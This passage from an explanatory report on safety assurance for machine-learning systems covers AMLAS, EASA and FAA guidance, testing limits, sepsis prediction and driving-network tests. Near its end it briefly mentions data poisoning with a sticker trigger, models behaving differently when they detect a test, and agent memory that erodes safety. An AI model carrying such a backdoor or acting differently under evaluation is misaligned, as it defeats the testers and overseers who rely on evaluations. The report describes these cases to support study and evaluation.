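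Experience in service can also expose errors in the first stage. Developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, and using the system in clinics revealed hazards that nobody had listed during design. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. A test of classification alone would have counted this as a success.

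### What AMLAS covers

The York group wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that ends before release. Hawkins and colleagues said in 2021 that the method has "a primary focus on off-line supervised learning", and the 2025 article keeps that focus. Paterson and colleagues leave unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and continuous assurance during operation to future work. They have in mind conventional networks such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models.

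Some stages of AMLAS are easier to apply to reinforcement learning than others. Hawkins and colleagues expected that developers who use reinforcement learning could benefit from the guidance on safety requirements and data. One group has since applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatments and determined how the model's recommendations could lead to them, which doesn't require labels. The later stages of the stop-sign example do require labels, because the testers compare every predicted box with a true one. For the AI Clinician, testers have no known correct dose to compare with each recommendation.

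Hawkins and others have also applied the full method to a system that raises wildfire alerts. An independent group built the SMIRK safety case, which is some evidence that engineers can use the method. Evidence that the method makes systems safer would have to come from those systems' record in service. Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. They report that AMLAS has supported guidance in defence and healthcare, and the development of ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

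### Learning assurance in Europe

AMLAS helps developers argue that a component is safe, while regulators must decide which components to accept. The established approach in aviation is development assurance, in which developers follow a controlled process and show at each step that they have met the requirements. EASA has extended this with learning assurance, a set of planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component has to meet a specified level of performance, do well on unseen data, and stay reliable in all foreseeable conditions. The evidence therefore concerns the data and the training at least as much as the code. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) lists the operational design domain among the framework's central definitions.

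Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through the tests. EASA's process for learned functions is shaped like a W because it goes down and up twice. Developers first go down by setting the requirements, preparing the data and training the model, then go up to the middle peak by verifying the trained model. They go down again to turn the model into software for the aircraft's hardware, then verify this version, which EASA calls the inference model, and integrate it into the system. The second descent serves the same purpose as the repeated tests in the final stage of AMLAS.

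EASA applies the process to what it calls an AI/ML constituent, a unit between the whole system and a single item. It contains at least one item with a learned model and the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In SMIRK, the two models and the code that resizes the camera images would probably form one constituent.

### Limits by type of learning

Aviation authorities require more evidence for items whose failure could do more harm. They use development assurance levels from A to E, where E means that a failure has no effect on safety. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, limits the use of machine learning according to these levels. The table shows what EASA will accept initially.

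| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised | Unsupervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | No | No | Deferred |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | No | No | Deferred |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Yes | No | Deferred |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload | Yes | Yes | Deferred |

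EASA applies corresponding limits to air traffic systems, which have their own criticality scales. On the scale for air traffic software, where level 1 is the most critical, EASA excludes supervised learning from levels 1 and 2 and allows unsupervised learning only at level 4.

If cars used aviation's scale, a pedestrian detector like SMIRK's would probably belong at level B or above because its mistakes can kill someone, and EASA currently accepts no machine learning at those levels. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give an item a lower level because an independent item guards against its failure. EASA does not permit such reductions for items inside an AI/ML constituent, so a developer can't use a backup to bring a learned model down to a level where EASA accepts machine learning.

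EASA bases the limits on gaps in the evidence. For supervised learning, it has little operational experience with its guidance, and there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. Methods for showing compliance are even less mature for unsupervised learning. EASA gives the example of generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. For a labelled task, developers can calculate this bound from the rate of wrong answers, but without labels they first have to decide what counts as an error. EASA concedes that current technology may not meet some of its objectives and plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

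A separate scale in the concept paper describes how much authority the machine has. At Level 1, it assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, it can also select and carry out actions, but the person oversees and can override them. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. A landing aid that only gives advice would be at Level 1, but it could still need a high assurance level if wrong advice could lead to a crash.

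### From guidance to rules

EASA has gradually widened the scope of its guidance. The first issue, from December 2021, covered only "nonadaptive supervised learning", as Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported. It required labelled training data and a model that stays fixed in operation. The 2024 issue added the first objectives for unsupervised learning and extended the guidance to Level 2 systems.

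The concept papers are guidance. Binding rules need a formal procedure, which EASA began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. Like the 2024 guidance, the notice covers AI that assists people and teams of people and machines.

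The notice sets out a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second notice, due in 2026, would apply it to the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and the list included the first notice but not a second. Aviation Week had reported a plan to complete the rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026.

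On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications. Comments closed on 12 August. Developers who want to use reinforcement learning in an aircraft can consult the draft, but EASA's proposed rules don't yet cover that method.

### Learned and learning AI in the United States

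In the first version of its roadmap, signed in July 2024, the FAA distinguishes models mainly by whether they still change in operation, and pays much less attention to whether they learned from labels or rewards. It wants separate methods of safety assurance for fixed models (learned AI) and models that keep learning (learning AI).

Developers can complete the assurance of a fixed model during design. After the model enters service, the FAA can oversee it through the programme that already monitors the safety of aircraft in operation. If conditions move outside the range the developers considered, that programme deals with the change as it would for any other equipment. Developers can also use data from service to train a new version, but they can release updates only as fast as they can assure them.

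A system that keeps learning produces too many versions to approve each one, so assurance has to address the learning process itself or take place during operation. The FAA warns that such a system may adapt in ways that worsen its performance, or may learn something that is inaccurate or holds only in a few situations. The agency expects existing regulations to be adequate for fixed models, because they already require any system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards. Continuing learning may need new regulations, such as certification that developers must renew periodically.

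The FAA estimated in 2024 that internationally agreed methods for highly critical fixed models might be possible within three to five years. It gave continuing learning a lower priority and expected work on it to remain in the discovery stage for more than three years.

Until such methods exist, the FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant and encourages gaining experience on projects where less is at stake, such as small drones. A failure that crashes a small drone endangers far fewer people than the same failure in an airliner, so level D may be enough even for a system that could cause the operator to lose control.

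Both agencies also rely on industry standards. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been preparing one for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The FAA's 2024 timetable listed it as a standard for learned AI but gave no completion date. The committee chose to begin with supervised learning that finishes before release.

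## Where does testing before deployment fall short even for a fixed supervised model?

Regulators have started with fixed supervised models because developers can produce the strongest evidence for them. But such a model can pass a careful test and still cause harm. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size, and conditions may change after release. A model that makes only small errors on single images may still steer a car off the road. A model's predictions may also change the cases it has to predict.

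### Failures too rare to find by testing

If a system handles n cases without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

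Cars that are only as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 5% chance of causing none and passing this test. Cars with half the human fatality rate would pass about 22% of the time, and even cars with a tenth of it would fail about 25% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less serious events and for more demanding claims. The times in the table are for the same hundred cars, and all the claims are at 95% confidence. The last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

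| Event (human rate per 100 million miles) | To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | To measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | To show a rate 20% lower than the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
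| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

A larger fleet would cover the required distance sooner but would not reduce it. The fatality rate used for comparison could also change during a long test. The US rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, has fallen since, and could fall again.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this result. Strigini considers it right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, but notes that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A developer who releases new software after 100 million miles therefore can't simply add those miles to the new version's record.

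Aviation sets a stricter target for failures that could destroy an airliner, usually less than one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still take about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to run two separately written programs, so that the system fails only if both do. If each program fails in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But two programmers may make the same mistake on the same difficult input. To rule this out, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing a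 single program to the original target. The same objection applies to a pair of neural networks, which may both fail to detect a pedestrian in an unusual costume because neither was trained on an example.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a probability of t/(t+s) that the system will survive another s hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of doing so for the next 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could support a stronger claim, but concluded that even the combined evidence was not enough to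 show that a program met the most demanding targets.

The best reply is to count that other evidence explicitly. Researchers including Littlewood and Strigini later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a limited statement of prior confidence. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, from design reviews and simulation, that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior beliefs that fit this statement. It assigns 90% probability to a rate of exactly a tenth of the human rate and 10% to a rate just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is most likely to pass the test.

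Let p be the human rate per mile and ε a tenth of it. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is no lower than

0.9exp(−εn) / (0.9exp(−εn) + 0.1exp(−pn)).

This reaches 95% after about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million from driving evidence alone. The saving depends entirely on starting at 90%, because an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 300 million miles. For the aviation target, starting at 90% with the same tenfold margin still requires about 830 million hours of testing. The argument therefore depends on whether reviews and simulations can justify so much confidence in a neural network when engineers can't trace its behaviour to requirements.

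Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies, but expect some uncertainty to remain at release. They therefore want regulations that change as evidence comes in from deployed vehicles.

### Changes in the conditions of use

Even a very large test measures a model's performance only under the conditions its cases came from. Learning theory usually assumes a single, stationary distribution, meaning that each kind of input keeps arriving equally often over time. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that algorithms and theory built on this assumption "break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications".

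Such a change, called distribution shift, can happen even when no new kinds of input appear. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at dusk. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test images appear at dusk, the measured miss rate is 1.45%. For a winter commuter who encounters half of their pedestrians at dusk, the same detector misses 5.5%. The National Academies describe this problem in medical imaging, where a hospital that treats military veterans or people from rural areas may use a model trained on patients at a university hospital. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common.

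Testers can prepare for a new mix of conditions by scoring each condition separately and reweighting the scores, but this doesn't help with kinds of input that were missing from the test. If 2% of the inputs in service are of a new kind, the error rate could rise by up to two percentage points (20 times SMIRK's limit on false alarms), and the old test can't narrow that range.

A narrow operational design domain reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The National Academies point out that many systems work in "open worlds", where new vehicles, objects or diseases appear even inside that domain. Developers can also train a model to tolerate many distributions, but the model may then be so conservative that it performs poorly.

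### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes this first version as a regression formula with static coefficients, so it was a fixed model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

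*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had calculated a new score every 15 minutes during these stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The study compared the scores with these outcomes using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

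Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan group measured 0.63. With alerts set for scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics, the group an early warning could help most.

The change of hospital doesn't fully explain the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces it to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan group used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and left out scores from after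 clinicians had acted. Singh adds that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but was answering a different question. The second of the four conditions, a sound way to score each output, was therefore in doubt as well as the fourth.

Later studies found more variation in the performance of Epic's first sepsis model. Its AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

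*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the hospital. It covers 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025 at four US health systems, with the same definition of sepsis at each. All four had switched to the second version of Epic's model, but the original still calculated scores in the background without showing them to anyone. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the coefficients and the definition were the same everywhere, the spread has to come mainly from differences between the hospitals, such as their patients, routines and record-keeping.

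Epic designed the second version so that each health system could adjust it to its own past patients before use, and all four did. It performed better than the original at every system, but the results still differed among them.

| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
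| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get a very different result. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but four in five of its flagged patients don't develop sepsis, because fewer than 2% of all its patients do.

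The group suggests that the model finds sepsis more easily when patients already have it on arrival than when it develops during a complicated hospital stay. Michigan and Oregon contributed data only from large referral hospitals, which treat more complex patients. The evaluation also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, because Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available.

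Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients before relying on it. This is the best available way to check a model that is moved to a new hospital, but the result will become less reliable as the hospital's patients and routines change.

### Accurate predictions and bad driving

A model can also do well on individual inputs from the setting where it will be used and still control a system badly. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of testing networks that steer a car from camera images. In dataset testing, testers compare the network's steering angles on a recorded sequence of images with the correct angles. In closed-loop testing, the network steers a simulated car, so each angle affects the images it receives next.

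The group used three publicly available networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a competition run by the online education company Udacity. The networks had been developed with 33,808 images from a human driver's journey. A commercial simulator generated 90 driving scenarios from 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and the car's speed. Together, the scenarios covered every pair of attribute values at least once.

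Each network took both tests on every scenario. It passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The dataset test used a limit on average steering error that was meant to be equally strict. A car at 30 km/h travels about 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. A constant error of about 2.5 degrees would take it one metre off course over that distance, so the network had to average less than that to pass.

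| Network | Passed both | Passed dataset test only | Passed closed-loop test only | Failed both | Share with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

Nearly all the disagreements were of the dangerous kind, where a network passed the dataset test but failed in the closed loop. Across the three networks, there were 194 passes on the dataset test, and in 150 of those cases (77%) the car then strayed too far from the centre of its lane. The failure rate over all closed-loop tests was 83%, so scenarios that passed the dataset test were only slightly less likely to fail than average. A fail was more informative, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed the dataset test also failed in the closed loop. In the other two, the car stayed just within the limit because the road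 was short.

In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane because small errors in the same direction had accumulated. By the calculation behind the 2.5-degree limit, a steady error of one degree would take a car at 30 km/h a metre off course in about seven seconds. In the dataset test, the network's mistakes don't affect the next image, which always shows the road from the correct position. In the closed loop, where the network steers the car, each mistake moves the car towards positions that the recorded images don't show. The network's steering therefore helps create the conditions of use, and the test images no longer represent them.

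The exact percentages depend on the chosen limits and on these networks, which drove poorly. Halving the limit for the dataset test changed the counts but left many disagreements. The simulated images probably affected the result less. When the group matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones, average errors were similar in more than 95% of the pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur.

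Closed-loop testing is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. To save time, Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as particular weather or road types, in which the dataset test could replace it. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. At half an hour per scenario, the 18,450 independent cases needed for a one-point margin would take just over a year on one computer.

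Closed-loop tests therefore tend to be small. SMIRK's developers tested the detector alone on more than 200,000 images, but their closed-loop test had only 25 scripted encounters, in which the car hit the pedestrian twice. Even if those encounters were a random sample from real traffic, the true collision rate could be as high as 23% at 95% confidence. The National Academies observe that machine learning research usually evaluates only the model, and often only its accuracy, and they call for better methods of testing whole systems.

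### Predictions that change their own data

The steering networks altered their inputs within seconds. A risk score can do the same over months by changing how people act. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to call a doctor who gives antibiotics in time, the predicted organ failure may never happen.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Before release, 60% of its alerts are correct. Once clinicians act on the alerts, they prevent 40 of those cases, so only 20% of the alerts appear correct, even though the model flags the same patients as before.

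*Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for such effects. Ordinary learning theory evaluates a model f on data from a fixed distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(f), the distribution that arises once f is in use. A test before deployment uses data from the old practice, so it measures f's error on D, but the error in service depends on D(f). Collecting more test cases from the old practice gives a more precise estimate of the error on D but doesn't reduce the difference between the two errors.

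Retraining on newer data may not solve the problem, because the new model changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on one model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough. That model is the best choice for the data it produces, but a different model, if deployed, could still have a lower error on the data it produced. If the effect on the data is strong, retraining may never settle.

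The 2026 sepsis study shows how hard these effects are to measure. Its definition of sepsis counts an infection only if clinicians order a laboratory culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so help create the label that makes the alert correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy.

They offer two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new model arrived, and the hospitals had already been acting on alerts from the old one. The stable rate is limited evidence, though, because the alerts could have led clinicians to record extra cases while early treatment prevented a similar number.

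A hospital can avoid the problem by testing a model silently, so that its scores can't influence anyone. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent test also can't show what will happen once clinicians see the scores. A hospital could test that by switching on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and comparing how many patients die. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole system instead of the accuracy of its predictions. The 2026 study had no such comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model saves lives.

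A supervised model's parameters can stay fixed while the hospital or road where it is used changes, so it also needs monitoring in service. This is harder than testing before release because correct answers are often missing. SMIRK's simulator provided every pedestrian's position, but a car on a real road has no such record. In the sepsis study, patients whose infection nobody treated could not count as cases, so the records can't show how many of them the model missed.

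## What can be tested when a model is trained without labels?

A supervised model often has no correct answers to check its outputs against once it is in service, and a model trained without labels may have none from the start. Testers can still test such a model with labelled data, as they did with SMIRK's anomaly detector, because the four conditions don't concern how a model was trained. Problems arise when nobody can define the correct output or important cases are too rare to collect.

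### Groups with no correct answer

A clustering algorithm groups similar records. An airline's analysts might cluster landings by speed, height and rate of descent to find unusual ones. The k-means algorithm starts with k provisional group centres, assigns each landing to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If the airline freezes the centres, the rule that assigns a new landing to a group is a fixed function. Testers still can't score its outputs, because the landings have no labels for their correct groups.

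The analysts also have to choose k, the number of groups, and each choice gives a different grouping. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran k-means on the same cell measurements with 6, 10, 14 and 18 groups. A biologist would infer a different number of cell types from each result.

Analysts often choose between groupings by scoring how compact and well separated the groups are. Many of these scores assume roughly round groups, which real data seldom form. Wycik and colleagues cite studies in which two popular scores tended to underestimate the number of groups in gene-activity data and another greatly overestimated it.

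Another approach checks whether the same groups reappear when the data change. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* describes an early form of it. The CARVE software draws two random subsamples, clusters each, and compares the groupings of the records they share. It measures agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. CARVE also trains a classifier on the groups from one subsample, predicts groups for the records left out, and compares the predictions with a fresh clustering of those records. It repeats both checks many times and shows which groups and records are unstable.

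Groups that change with every subsample can't support a safety decision, but stable groups may still be useless. Wycik and colleagues warn that simple groupings are often very stable without giving any insight, so they add the prediction check. A useless grouping can pass that check too. If the landings split cleanly by runway length, the split will reappear in every subsample and a classifier will predict it almost perfectly, even though the split doesn't separate dangerous landings from safe ones. Stability can also point to the wrong number of groups. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) cites a result showing that this may happen with some methods when the data are not symmetric.

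For a safety case, the analysts have to state how the groups will be used. Suppose the airline will send a safety reviewer only the landings in two of the groups. Experts can then label a random sample of landings as safe or unsafe, and testers can count the unsafe ones that fall in the other groups. This gives an ordinary error rate for that use of the groups, even though nobody has shown that the groups are correct.

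### Anomalies too rare to collect

An anomaly detector has a clearer task, since experts can usually agree that a cracked turbine blade is an anomaly. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of anomalies, a developer must show that it catches about 300 labelled anomalies without a miss (the 3/n rule). If anomalies occur once in 10,000 cases, experts have to screen about 3 million cases to find that many. At ten seconds per case, this takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years for one person. If the detector misses one anomaly, the developer needs about 474 anomalies, and experts have to screen about 4.7 million cases.

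Experts cannot learn how many anomalies a detector missed by checking only the cases it flagged. They must also check unflagged cases, where anomalies are even rarer. If one case in 10,000 is anomalous and the detector misses 1% of anomalies, it misses one per million cases, and ruling out a miss rate that high requires checking about 3 million cases.

False alarms are easier to measure because normal cases are plentiful, but even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who respond. If one case in 10,000 is an anomaly, a detector that flags every anomaly and 1% of normal cases would raise about 100 false alarms for each real anomaly.

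A detector that catches all 300 anomalies in a test also supports a claim only about the mix of anomalies in that sample. A kind that makes up 0.5% of all anomalies has a 22% chance of being absent from the sample. The detector could miss every anomaly of that kind and still meet the 1% claim. The test gives no evidence about kinds that have never occurred, though detectors are often installed to catch them. The National Academies point out that it is hard to anticipate how something new may enter a system's surroundings, and that researchers still need benchmark data for novelty detection.

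Developers can create anomalies instead of waiting for them. In an afternoon, a tester could add the vibration pattern of a worn bearing to 300 recordings of healthy engines. If the detector catches all 300, that supports the claim that it misses fewer than 1% of faults made this way. The result applies to real worn bearings only if they produce similar vibrations, and the tester can add only faults that somebody has thought of.

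Experts can review a detector's alarms to see how many are useful, but this doesn't show how many anomalies the detector missed. Developers can also train several detectors on different samples of the data and compare their alarms. Disagreement is a warning sign, but detectors that agree may all miss the same anomalies. These limits on testing help explain why EASA initially accepts unsupervised learning only where a failure would have minor effects at worst.

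### Pretrained models adapted to one task

Testers can easily measure how well a self-supervised network fills in blanked-out patches of road images, but cars don't need to perform this task. Once a carmaker has adapted the network to detect pedestrians, testers can test it as they would any supervised model.

The size of the pretraining collection makes it harder to keep the test data independent of the model. A carmaker might pretrain on millions of images from its fleet and later pick some of them to label for the test. The network may perform better on those images than on new ones, even though it can't have memorised labels that didn't exist yet. The problem can be worse with text, because a web page that contains a published test may also contain its answers.

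Suppose a fifth of the test cases were in the pretraining data, and the model gets 99% of those right but 90% of the others. Measured accuracy is then 91.8%, but users with new cases can expect 90%. Developers who have the pretraining data can search it for duplicates of the test cases. A company that adapts another company's network often can't do this, so it should collect fresh test cases after the network's release.

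Shortcut learning remains a risk even when the test data are new. The National Academies describe it as a model relying on a pattern that accompanies the right answer without causing it. If most pedestrians in the pretraining and test images are near a crossing, the detector may partly be recognising crossings. Developers who foresee such a pattern can design their training data to avoid it, but a company that adapts somebody else's network can't redesign the data it was pretrained on.

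An attacker could also plant images in a public collection so that the network fails whenever a particular sticker is in view. A random sample of road images almost certainly won't include the sticker.

The National Academies judge that formal verification can't scale up enough to provide meaningful safety guarantees for the largest pretrained networks, often called foundation models.

### Evaluations of general-purpose language models

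A general-purpose language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Its developers then train it with examples and rewards to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a letter, write a program or answer a chemistry question. It has no single intended function, so no one definition of an error covers all its outputs. It also has no single distribution of inputs, so its true error in service, R, has no definite value.

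Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such models are used across so many sectors that comprehensive testing before release is very difficult. Performance on one task is also a poor guide to performance on another. Leading models can answer expert-level science questions yet fail to count the objects in an image, so a developer can't assume that a model that passes a hard test will manage an easier task.

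Developers evaluate particular abilities and hazards. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network. A success proves that it can, at least with the prompts and tools used in the test. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more computing time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, adds that a model's ability to complete a task is little guide to when it will attempt the task. Developers need separate evaluations of how the model tends to behave.

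Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. Bengio and colleagues say that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. They warn that benchmarks vary greatly in quality, stop distinguishing between models once most scores are near the top, and miss risks from new kinds of use.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems search for ways to make the model cause harm, and they can adapt their attacks to what they find. The results depend on the team's members and instructions, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues therefore caution that failing to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

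Testers can still calculate an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers for a fixed list of prompts. If 3,000 random draws from the list produce none, the rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But at a rate just under 0.1%, a user who makes 700 attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Attackers also write prompts that aren't on the list and repeat whatever works.

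Developers report their evaluations in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, covers the model's abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons and to automating AI research, as well as misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. It concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also argues by comparison, stating that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties.

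Such a comparison can be sound, but it depends on the earlier model's assessment. A model that is no more capable overall may still be better at one dangerous task. Small increases can also add up over successive versions. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

None of these conclusions gives an error rate for a particular use. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters can estimate that rate by defining a serious error and having doctors check summaries of its own letters. If 300 randomly chosen summaries contain no serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The result applies only to the prompt, settings and type of letter used in the test.

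For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the task, the method used to draw out the model's abilities and the criteria for success. They should also state the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a safety risk. These details partly serve the same purpose as SMIRK's operational design domain, which is to show where a result applies.

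### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

A company can leave a language model's weights unchanged after release, but the model's answers still depend on all the text it receives, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, stored notes from earlier sessions and any documents it looks up. Many companies also build agents, which are systems where a model uses tools for tasks such as reading files or sending emails. A change to the text or the tools can change what the system does.

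*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in a formula. After ℓ past interactions, an agent with memory design a receives a request x and retrieves text r_a(x, ℓ) from its memory. The model π then samples an answer y from the distribution π(· | x, r_a(x, ℓ)). Testers can hold π fixed, but ℓ grows with use, so the same request can later lead to a different answer. The agent therefore fails the first of the four conditions, even though the model meets it.

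In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how far such changes can weaken safety. They had a programming agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, practise fixing real software faults for three rounds. The agent summarised its experience as strategies and kept them in memory. They then gave it requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without the strategies in memory.

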